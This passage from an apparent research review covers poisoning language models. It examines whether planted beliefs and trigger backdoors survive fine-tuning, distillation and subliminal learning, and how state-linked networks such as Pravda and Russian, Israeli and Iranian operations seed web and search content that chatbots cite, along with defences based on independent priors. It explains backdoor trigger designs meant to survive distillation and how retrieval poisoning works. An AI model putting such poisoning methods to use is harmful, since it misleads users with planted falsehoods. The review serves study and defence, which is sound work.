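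The poison for the belief attack was a set of short chats in which an assistant always gave the attacker's answer. The chats covered 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 40 differently worded questions for training and 10 more for testing. The chats imitated the markup of five existing assistants, but not the markup the researchers later used for their own assistant.

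After both rounds of tuning, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. Texas is over one and a half times the size of California, but when asked whether it is larger, one 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller and invented an area for each state.

Two of the three backdoors also survived. The gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts, and models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their private prompts than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack. The third backdoor was for harmful requests, and its trigger often made the model incoherent but did not consistently produce more unsafe answers.

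The finding that 0.001 per cent of the training data can be enough applies only to the gibberish attack. The researchers tested planted beliefs only at 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens. If they divided these evenly among the 100 comparisons, each received about a million tokens, the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues found necessary.

### A smaller effect after tuning

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a similar experiment with a less alarming result. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens of text per parameter. The planted passages in each model's training data favoured one brand over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned the models on unpoisoned chat and safety examples from the Olmo 3 project.

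They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored when the planted passages made up 0.1 per cent of the training text.

| Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning | Share of the effect left |
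|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining on poisoned data affected all five model sizes about equally, but tuning removed much more of the effect from the larger models. After tuning, the amount of poison made little difference in the largest model, where the effect was 2.3 points with 0.001 per cent poison and 2.6 points with 0.1 per cent. Effects of two or three points may not be real, because each score is based on 20 test questions per pair of brands and the paper gives no margins of error.

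These figures are for passages with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. Passages without labels look more like ordinary web text, and their effect on the largest model fell from 18.2 points before tuning to −0.3 after it. About half the effect remained in the smallest model.

The untuned models also provide limited evidence on whether the number of planted passages matters more than their share. With the share fixed at 0.001 per cent, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text. But the largest model may also have learned more from each passage, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

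### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers define survival. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if a poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after tuning. They gave a few examples of the belief attack before tuning but did not measure it, so they can't say how much of it tuning removed. Some of the small effects in the other experiment might also count as persistent by this standard.

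The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of brands, some 50 times the average per comparison in the earlier experiment. Model size doesn't fully explain it either, because the model sizes in the two experiments overlap between about 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and the strength of the belief attack.

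The form of the poison may matter more. Zhang and colleagues planted 4,000 different exchanges in five kinds of chat markup, which could have taught the model to give the attacker's answer in any chat. Graf and colleagues used only 40 passages for each model, all in one format. At the highest dose, the largest model must have read each passage thousands of times. That model may have learned the wording better than the preference, although it applied the preference to new questions before tuning.

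The tuning data and procedure also differed. Only Zhang and colleagues added preference tuning, which makes it more surprising that their planted beliefs survived, but their tuning may have changed the weights less overall. To find the cause, someone would have to apply both tuning procedures to the same poisoned models.

### Tuning on other subjects

Fine-tuning makes a set of example answers more probable. It does not search the model for errors, and a belief about rivers may remain simply because no example concerns rivers. Let *m* be the model's preference for the false answer, measured as the log-probability of "the Yangtze" minus that of "the Nile". If *L* is the model's error on one tuning example and *η* is the learning rate, a small training step changes the preference by approximately:

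Δ*m* ≈ −*η* ∇*m* · ∇*L*

The gradients ∇*m* and ∇*L* give how much the preference and the error would change with each weight. An example about the Nile could have an error gradient that pushes strongly against the false belief. For an example about writing a polite email, the two gradients are mostly unrelated, so their product is probably close to zero and the belief barely changes.

The failed backdoor fits this account, because safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests and that backdoor was meant to make it comply. However, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour after so little pretraining.

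The brand experiment shows that tuning on other subjects can weaken a belief. General chat and safety examples probably contain little about Citroën and Renault, yet most of the preference disappeared in the larger models. Many small side effects may have added up over a long round of tuning, or the preference may still be in the weights but no longer affect answers in the new chat format. Graf and colleagues tested the tuned models only in that format, so their results fit both explanations.

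The distinction may not matter much for a prior-based check, because the check also queries the model in its chat format. It would matter if a retrieved page worded like the planted text could restore the old preference, which neither experiment tested.

### How a teacher's false claim reaches a student

In distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, describe two common methods. In text-based distillation, a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them and trains the student to write the same answers. In logit-based distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to the possible next tokens. A simple version of the second method minimises this quantity at each position in the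 text:

Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) · log [*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)]

The sum runs over the possible tokens *v*, and *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "the Nile" a probability of 60 per cent and "the Yangtze", the false answer, 40 per cent. If the developer keeps only the teacher's most probable answer, the student is trained on "the Nile" and learns nothing false. Training on the probabilities would also teach the student to give some probability to "the Yangtze".

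With text alone, the number of false answers in the student's training data is roughly:

false answers = *N* · *q* · *b*

*N* is the number of questions, *q* is the share that concern the planted claim, and *b* is how often the teacher gives the false answer to those questions. The attacker can try to raise *b*, but the developer sets *N* and *q* by choosing the questions.

In practice, *q* is very small. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, searched large collections of training questions for subjects that attackers had poisoned, such as opinions of Donald Trump. At most 0.24 per cent of the questions were relevant, and in a collection of 3.2 million almost none were. When poisoned teachers answered general questions, less than 0.1 per cent of the resulting text contained planted content. Poisoning the teacher more heavily helps the attacker only until *b*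 reaches its maximum of 1.

In a collection of 939,343 questions, 0.24 per cent is about 2,250. That many false answers would be near the lower end of the range Slocum and colleagues found for planting a belief, though most answers are shorter than the documents they used. But questions comparing two particular rivers would be much rarer than questions about a famous politician, so the student would probably see only a handful of false answers about the rivers.

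Liang and colleagues also designed an attack to get around this limit by hiding the planted text inside ordinary training examples, so that the teacher repeats it when answering unrelated questions. Students showed the planted behaviour about as often as their teachers did. But users would easily notice an assistant that brought up the Yangtze in answers about cookery, so the method seems better suited to a slogan or an advertisement than to a belief that has to stay hidden.

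Chaudhari and colleagues found that planted behaviour passed readily from teacher to student when the developer's questions did cover the poisoned subject. They added 25 poisoned examples to the roughly 10,000 used to instruction-tune a teacher model. The examples taught it to give biased answers on one kind of task, such as recommending an invented shop when summarising product reviews. The teacher gave biased answers 69.4 per cent of the time, and its student 76.9 per cent. In a broader version of the attack, students showed the bias on unfamiliar tasks about 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers.

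The attacker in this experiment knew what kinds of questions the student would train on and could poison the teacher's instruction data, perhaps by bribing the contractors who write it. Someone who only publishes web pages has neither advantage. The planted behaviour also appeared across a whole category of tasks, which gives a student many more chances to learn it than a single false fact would.

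### Backdoors in distillation

A backdoor is harder to pass on to a student, because the teacher behaves normally unless the developer's questions contain the trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused at least 98.5 per cent of such requests. Students that learned only from the teachers' text refused 1.7 per cent on average, slightly less than models that had no distillation.

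Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5 per cent on average and 85.5 per cent in the worst case, where the trigger was a combination of common words that also appeared in the distillation questions. Mansurov and colleagues took this trigger design from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which uses it to help backdoors survive distillation.

A planted belief doesn't need a trigger, so any question on the subject can bring it out. Text-based distillation may therefore be a weaker barrier to beliefs than to backdoors. But the teacher's text won't contain the false claim if nobody asks the teacher about the subject.

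### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait to a student model through text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it tended to name cats. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student were built on the same base model.

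The effect also seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B. A setting called the rank controls how many weights LoRA adds to the model. When the preference was for wolves, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only to 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

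Changing the prompt could also remove the effect. The student that named wolves half the time did so in only 12.9 per cent of answers when the researchers left out the standard introductory instructions it had seen in training. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent results with OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their own explanation applies there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

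A fondness for wolves is a broad preference, and a false fact might not pass from teacher to student in the same way. The closest evidence comes from Mansurov and colleagues, who trained teacher models on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and then trained student models on number sequences the teachers had written. One student's score rose from 26.3 to 29.8 per cent. However, a student whose teacher had never trained on the test scored 28.3 per cent, which is three fewer correct answers out of 198.

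The gain was larger on ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, where the same student scored 56.3 per cent with the specially trained teacher and 47.4 per cent with the ordinary one. The specially trained teacher had trained on separate practice questions, so the student may have learned a general skill at such tests rather than particular facts. All the students came from the same model family as their teachers, and the researchers ran most experiments only once.

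A shared base model creates a more direct risk than subliminal learning. If an attacker poisons the base model's pretraining data, a student built on it starts with the planted claim in its weights, whatever its teacher writes. When the teacher and student come from different model families, as when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, the student would most likely learn the teacher's false claim only from text about the subject.

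### When model-written text returns to the web

People also publish what assistants write, and crawlers may collect it for the next generation of models. The limit that Liang and colleagues found doesn't apply in the same way here, because someone writing a web page about rivers will ask an assistant about rivers.

Suppose *n* pages on a subject exist and a share *s* of them make the false claim. If people then publish *k* more pages written by a model, and a share *b* of those are false, the new share is:

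*s*′ = (*s* · *n* + *b* · *k*) / (*n* + *k*)

The false share grows only if *b* is larger than *s*, that is, if the model states the claim more often than the existing pages do. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, models gave false answers less often than their training passages did. If the same held on the web, answers from memory would gradually dilute the falsehood.

Retrieval could change this by adding more false pages to the training data. In the earlier example, 10,000 accurate pages about the Nile and the Yangtze and 250 planted ones gave a false share of 2.4 per cent. Suppose people publish 2,000 more pages using an assistant that retrieves a planted page each time and repeats its claim 46 per cent of the time, the rate at which one planted document misled GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions. The false share would rise to 9.6 per cent. An attacker who had poisoned only live search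 would then also have reached the training data, without planting anything more.

That example is a worst case, because most searches would return accurate pages about such well-known rivers. A planted page is more likely to rank high on an obscure subject. Even a modest number of copies could help a model learn the claim there, because the original pages alone may have been too few.

### Models with long reinforcement learning

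Neither experiment that began with pretraining included reinforcement learning, and the largest model in either had 7 billion parameters. Many current assistants go through long reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program can check. How much of a planted belief would remain after this training is unknown.

A planted belief could plausibly survive post-training or be lost during it. Rewarding a model for solving equations does not directly train it to change a belief about rivers. But the side effects of many updates might weaken the belief, much as further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on factual questions could correct the belief directly if the developer happened to include a question about it. But if another language model judged the answers and had learned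 the same planted claim, it would reward the false answer.

The reasoning model that Slocum and colleagues tested doesn't settle the matter, because they planted the false claims after its reinforcement learning was over.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones survive to the end of training. The same method would work for beliefs. A developer could add invented facts about a nonexistent river to the pretraining data, then ask the model about the river after each stage of post-training. Outside researchers with enough computing power could run this test themselves using Olmo 3's published data and methods.

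## State-linked content networks accused of grooming language models

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites whose operators translate Russian articles in bulk and republish them in dozens of languages. It is separate from the Soviet-era newspaper of the same name. Several research groups accuse the network of LLM grooming, the mass publication of online content to change what language models say. Training crawlers and search crawlers can both read its pages, so the network could in principle carry out a coordinated attack on both training data and retrieval.

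The accusation is fully true only if the publishers meant to influence language models, their text entered training data, and chatbots repeat its claims because of that training. The last point is the hardest to show, because a chatbot can also repeat a claim it found in a search or one the user's question suggested.

### Who runs the network and what it publishes

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) place the network in Moscow in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, a report for the American company NewsGuard. Neither location shows who in the Russian government, if anyone, directs the network.

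According to the website Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, found that the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 in 2024. Most of this material is copied.

The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, proposed in February 2025 that the network's real audience was language models. Its researchers had found the websites so hard for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be feeding text to automated systems. The group's 2026 follow-up, *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, puts the network's output at more than three million articles a year.

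Awkward design is weak evidence of intent to influence models. Anyone who machine-translated thousands of articles a day would probably end up with clumsy websites, whoever the audience was. The operators might also want search-engine traffic or a large output to show their funders. DFRLab considers the intention to influence models almost certain and describes how the sites' sitemaps help crawlers find new pages. But ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps to get their articles listed in search engines.

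### The Social Design Agency's plans

Clearer evidence of intent comes from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public-relations firm under American, British and EU sanctions. It is best known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. In 2026 reporters obtained internal files that describe the firm's later work.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) examines 73 of these files, dated May 2023 to April 2026. A planning document about Germany, dated 15 January, claims that the project had already created 200,000 web pages. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reports what appears to be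 the same project in a list of plans for 2026, which calls it a "self-filling knowledge base" driven by AI.

A proposal for Armenia, dated two months before the country's June election, described a site cloned from Wikipedia. Editors would monitor traffic and insert Russia-friendly material into the most-read pages. Baker and Bengani separately found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, created in January, that their hosting company had recently suspended.

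The files are probably genuine. Most carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers recognised the content and style from an earlier leak. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian network address. Who wrote each file is less certain. Laine and colleagues say some could have come from the Russian presidential administration, whose officials appear in the leaked chats discussing funds and approvals.

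The word "train" in the German plan is ambiguous. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* interprets the leaked plans as an attempt to shape what AI systems will later "know". But a target of six platforms a month doesn't fit pretraining well, because an outsider can't choose when a company trains a model, and the result takes months to reach users. The planners may have meant getting six assistants to find and cite the articles, or they may not have distinguished between training and retrieval.

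These documents show that people working with the SDA wanted to influence AI systems, but not that the Pravda network's operators had the same aim or that the German project worked. The plan doesn't name its websites, so outsiders can't look for the 200,000 pages in Common Crawl or in chatbots' citations. Internal reports from the same leak claim over 10 million views for one false story and over 86 million for another, but a contractor has an obvious reason to exaggerate such figures.

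Operators in another Russian campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Plans and progress reports from such campaigns are better evidence of the operators' aims than of their results.

A case OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 has some relevance to the same debate but shows less about intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert group in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere.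 The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that directed people to the site, and most of the posts reached few people.

Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*, reports that OpenAI considered the operation notable for building an institution that looked credible and could grow. Such an institution's website might be more likely than a crude propaganda page to rank well in search results or pass a data filter. However, the operators were using a language model to write for human readers, which is different from trying to change the model's answers to other people.

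### Propaganda in the training archives

Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But DFRLab found that the network was adding pages much faster than the crawler was archiving them.

Forty thousand Pravda pages would make up about 0.002 per cent of a monthly web crawl, even if the crawl collected all of them. Many would also fail a developer's filters. The early filters in the Olmo 3 project kept 15 per cent of crawled documents. At that rate, 6,000 of the Pravda pages would remain before deduplication and quality scoring removed more.

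Those pages would be spread across every subject the network writes about. Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about one claim to make a model believe it, although they trained a finished assistant on the documents. A few repeated stories might reach that number across all the network's languages, especially if other websites copied them. The English pages in Common Crawl look too few to reach it for most of the network's claims.

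DFRLab is less cautious and expects that this material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. It cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that experiment planted a response to a secret trigger, not a belief. The point about languages is stronger, because a false claim competes with less true text in a language that few websites use.

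The audit's clearest sign of propaganda in a model's weights is that Llama 3.1 405B Base recited the article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which came from RT rather than Pravda. RT published it in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had been promoting such stories to human readers for much longer. Propaganda can evidently enter training data even if nobody wrote it for a language model.

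The model also completed a press release from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, about a documentary on the Iraq War. Common Crawl can archive press releases like this one from websites in the Glassbridge network because they are ordinary text, but it can't archive the network's articles, which need JavaScript. The release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned it from there instead. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any Glassbridge articles or anything from Doppelgänger's site Reliable Russian News.

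A model can recite a text without believing it, because many other texts influence how it answers questions on the subject. To test for belief, DFRLab would have had to ask about the laboratories without quoting the article and then challenge the answer.

### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5

Sadeghi and Blachez reported in March 2025 that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test on 22 April and reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

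Researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through their public websites. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 responses. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda website, and only four did both.

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote five more about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The other three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the citations, the obscure ones produced 20, and the well-known falsehoods produced none, which lowered the average.

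The two groups also scored responses differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they identified it as disinformation, and that it didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules. Looser scoring would raise their own figure, but perhaps not to NewsGuard's level. Counting every response that cited Pravda or supported a false claim as a failure would give 51 of 416, or 12 per cent. An even looser method might also count answers that debunked a claim using other sources.

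An average also hides differences between the chatbots. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in almost a third of its 104 responses. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 per cent of its responses, but hardly ever cited Pravda. NewsGuard tested ten tools, and a few that behaved like Copilot or Gemini could have raised its average considerably.

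Both groups asked about claims they already knew the Pravda network had made, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users see those claims. Repeating each prompt 32 times in the second audit shows how consistently chatbots answer it, but the 416 responses still cover only 13 prompts.

### Grooming and data voids

A data void is a question on which little reliable material exists online, so poor sources dominate the results. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does, because the citations appeared when a prompt asked for details that mainstream coverage didn't contain. If grooming had worked, they reason, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of subjects.

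This is good evidence that the chatbots cited Pravda because its pages matched the question and had few competitors in the search results, but much weaker evidence about why somebody published the pages. On a well-covered subject, reliable articles would outrank a propaganda site even if its operators had tried hard to influence chatbots. Deliberate grooming through search would therefore succeed mostly in data voids, the same pattern the researchers found.

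Alyukov and colleagues recognise this possibility, but reply that a campaign designed to exploit data voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. That makes careful targeting unlikely. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many data voids without targeting them, and its operators may know this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, goes further and argues that propaganda outlets often adapt their articles for search engines mainly to reach AI models.

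Operators who aim to groom language models may do so by exploiting a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, so the two explanations are compatible. Publishing reliable pages on such subjects would help in either case, because searches could then find better sources. Whether the operators intended to groom models matters more for assigning blame and for predicting whether they will adapt if their current method stops working.

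The audit could not have detected much grooming through training. Common Crawl had archived only 37 English Pravda pages five months before the test, and developers had trained most of the tested models by then. A model could also repeat a claim it had learned in training without linking to Pravda. Of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, 17 cited no Pravda website. Those answers could have come from other websites, the wording of the prompt or the models' weights, and the researchers did not test these explanations separately. They argue that the chatbots are unlikely to have simply made up the answers, since several supported the same false claims.

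### Other tests of chatbots' answers

ISD put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18 per cent of the responses. The rate was just over 10 per cent for neutral queries and almost a quarter for queries designed to draw out pro-Russian views. ISD counted openly Russian state media as well as covert sites, so the Pravda network accounts for only part of the 18 per cent. A response that quoted RT to explain the Russian government's position would also count.

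The German public broadcaster NDR recorded two citations in 30 queries. This sample is too small to settle the dispute, because it is consistent with any true rate from about 1 to 22 per cent.

A larger test in 2026 concerned a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This supposed human rights group was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenaries, and is under American and EU sanctions. Miller, Perry and Devine ran the test for the British think tank Demos and reported it in *GEO for Geopolitics*. They wrote prompts in English, French and German about 50 of the group's stories, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. They gave the prompts to five models and collected 3,000 responses.

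The Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of the chatbot responses served the group's aims, either by endorsing a story or by treating it as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

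The table compares what each group counted.

| Test | Prompts | Response counted if it | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from Pravda | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same 13 prompts | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | 300 neutral and slanted queries | Contained Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
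| Miller and colleagues | 50 stories from one false charity | Endorsed the story or presented it as legitimate | 16.6% |

OpenAI objected that the Demos researchers had used GPT-4.1 Mini, which it has since retired, through its service for developers. Mistral said they had tested a raw model without the checks in its consumer assistant. These are fair objections to treating the results as what most people see, but they matter less for companies that build their own products on such models.

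The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots went along with about one in six leading questions, but argues that the report's claim that Russia designed the websites to influence AI is only an inference. *AI Manipulation*, a later summary by one of the researchers (Miller, 2026), gives some of the evidence for that inference. It reports that 98 per cent of the pages they audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, and that the responses contained 437 different links to the group's material across a set of connected sites. Openness to crawlers is weak evidence, because a website that sets no restrictions is open to every crawler. The connected sites are more suspicious, since they can make one source look like several.

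Miller describes the method as poisoning what models retrieve rather than their training data. The links support this description, because a chatbot that cites a page for a claim probably retrieved that page before generating the answer.

In a test, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots to summarise articles from RT and Sputnik, and most did so, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*. This may be a failure to enforce sanctions, but it isn't evidence of grooming, because the chatbots were doing what the user had asked.

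### The estimate of 500,000 responses a month

The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 504,060 Russian-influenced chatbot responses about Ukraine every month. It reached this number by multiplication, without looking at any real conversations. In symbols:

*E* = Σ *P* · *u* · *t* · *k* · *r*

The sum runs over the EU countries. *P* is a country's population, *u* the share of people who use chatbots for news, *t* the share of news questions that concern Ukraine, *k* the average number of prompts in a visit, and *r* the share of responses with Russian influence. An error in any of these factors changes the result proportionally.

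The estimate uses ISD's 18 per cent for *r*, a rate that depends on how many slanted queries ISD included. If people mostly ask neutral questions, a rate of about 10 per cent would be more suitable, and the estimate would fall to roughly 280,000. The estimate also uses ISD's definition of "Russian-influenced", which includes responses that merely cite Russian state media. The total therefore doesn't measure how many people read a false claim, and the number of responses connected to the Pravda network may be even smaller.

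The share of questions about Ukraine is the least reliable factor. The group took it from Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches. In the group's example, a topic that scores 50 beside another that scores 100 makes up a third of all searches, which is true only if people search for nothing else. Leaving subjects out of the comparison makes Ukraine's share too large. People may also ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for on Google.

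Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The group counted one visit a month for each person who uses chatbots for news, though many must visit more often. It also left out questions about the war that mention neither Ukraine nor Russia. Because some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, all by unknown amounts, "at least" is unjustified. The calculation makes a figure in the hundreds of thousands plausible, but the true number could be well outside that range.

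Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to pro-Kremlin websites between October and December 2025, according to an analysis reported in 24 Kanal's *Самые популярные чат-боты пиарят сайты с российской пропагандой*. Claude supplied nearly 10 per cent of the referrals to News Pravda. The figures aren't limited to the EU or Ukraine, and some of the visitors may have been researchers, but most people who read a chatbot's answer probably don't click on its sources. The visits confirm that chatbots show people these links in considerable numbers, but they aren't evidence of what the models learned in training.

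### Israel, China and Iran

There is more direct evidence of intent to influence chatbots for some Israeli-funded work than for the Pravda network. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) quotes a contract that the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed to the US Justice Department. The contract includes a promise of "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's election campaign, runs the firm. The $46.5 million covers the whole contract, and it is unclear how much of it is for the chatbot work.

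*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) notes that the articles are anonymous. The think tank published 124 reports in nine days, and Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited its material, according to YAC News, a smaller outlet.

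By the standard applied to the Russian cases, this is good evidence of intent and some evidence of success in retrieval. Nobody appears to have published an audit of how much of the material is in Common Crawl or whether any model has learned from it, and the think tank's reports are too recent for most current models to have trained on them. American disclosure rules made the contract public, while the Russian plans were leaked, but that difference doesn't affect how a chatbot treats the pages.

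A count of reports doesn't show how many contain falsehoods, and a government can try to influence chatbots with accurate but selective articles. The American Sunlight Project's definition of LLM grooming covers only false narratives, and coordinated poisoning also requires a false planted claim. To determine whether either term applies to the Israeli-funded reports, somebody would have to check them claim by claim, as researchers have done with some of Pravda's stories.

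The evidence of intent is weaker in the Chinese case, the Glassbridge network that Google's threat researchers identified in 2024. The network used pages that Common Crawl, which models train on, can archive only as empty shells, which suggests that its designers weren't thinking about training data. The press releases that did reach training data were ordinary publicity, and Llama also recalled the telephone numbers of some of the firms.

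An Iranian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real news outlets under seven invented names, according to CNA. OpenAI thinks a hired commercial operator may have been responsible. The operation apparently aimed to reach newspaper readers, but its method could affect language models more than a much larger volume of spam, because articles in established outlets would be more likely than Pravda pages to pass a quality filter or rank high in a search.

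### Which half of a coordinated attack this evidence shows

In these cases, chatbots retrieved and cited pages from the Pravda network, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the Israeli-funded think tank, and some answers endorsed false claims based on such pages. On training data, there is evidence that Pravda pages are in an archive that developers use and that one model memorised an article from RT. No published test has linked a chatbot's false answer to Pravda text in its training data.

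Researchers could run such a test by choosing claims that appeared only on Pravda websites during 2025 and using neutral questions to test two versions of an open model, one trained before that year and one after it, with search turned off. The older version's training data should contain nothing about the claims. If the newer version repeated them, and more often when they appeared on more pages in its training data, training would be the most likely cause. Olmo's developers publish their training data, so researchers could also check whether it included those pages.

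The data voids suggest that an attacker may often not need to poison the training data. A check based on the model's prior knowledge can reject a page about the Yangtze because the model has read thousands of texts about rivers. The check has much less knowledge to draw on when no reliable source has mentioned the subject of the page, such as an invented incident at a laboratory in Armenia. Astute RAG, for instance, lets a model write nothing from memory when it knows too little, so the retrieved page goes uncontradicted even though nobody has poisoned the model.

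## Where a defence can find knowledge independent of the poison

Instead of relying on the answering model's memory, a defence can check retrieved pages against an independent prior, a source of knowledge that the attacker's documents have not influenced. The defender has to judge independence claim by claim. An encyclopaedia that copied a planted river length can't confirm that length, but it may still be reliable on capital cities.

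A source can be independent of planted text because it uses data the attacker's pages never reached, because it predates anything the attacker published, or because it checks the claim by another method, such as measuring a river on satellite images instead of reading about it. The source must also be informative about the subject, since a coin toss is independent of the attacker too but provides no evidence about the claim.

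### A second model from another developer

The simplest candidate is another company's model. The defence sends it the user's question with search turned off and compares its answer with the page, which takes one extra model call. The second model could also replace one side of an existing check, such as the defence by Sui and colleagues that compares a model's memory with its retrieved documents. If the planted claim about the Yangtze reached only one company's training data, the second model will probably answer "the Nile" and reveal the conflict.

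However, developers collect much of their text from the same places, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, averaged across pairs. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 per cent. Some of the excess presumably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting.

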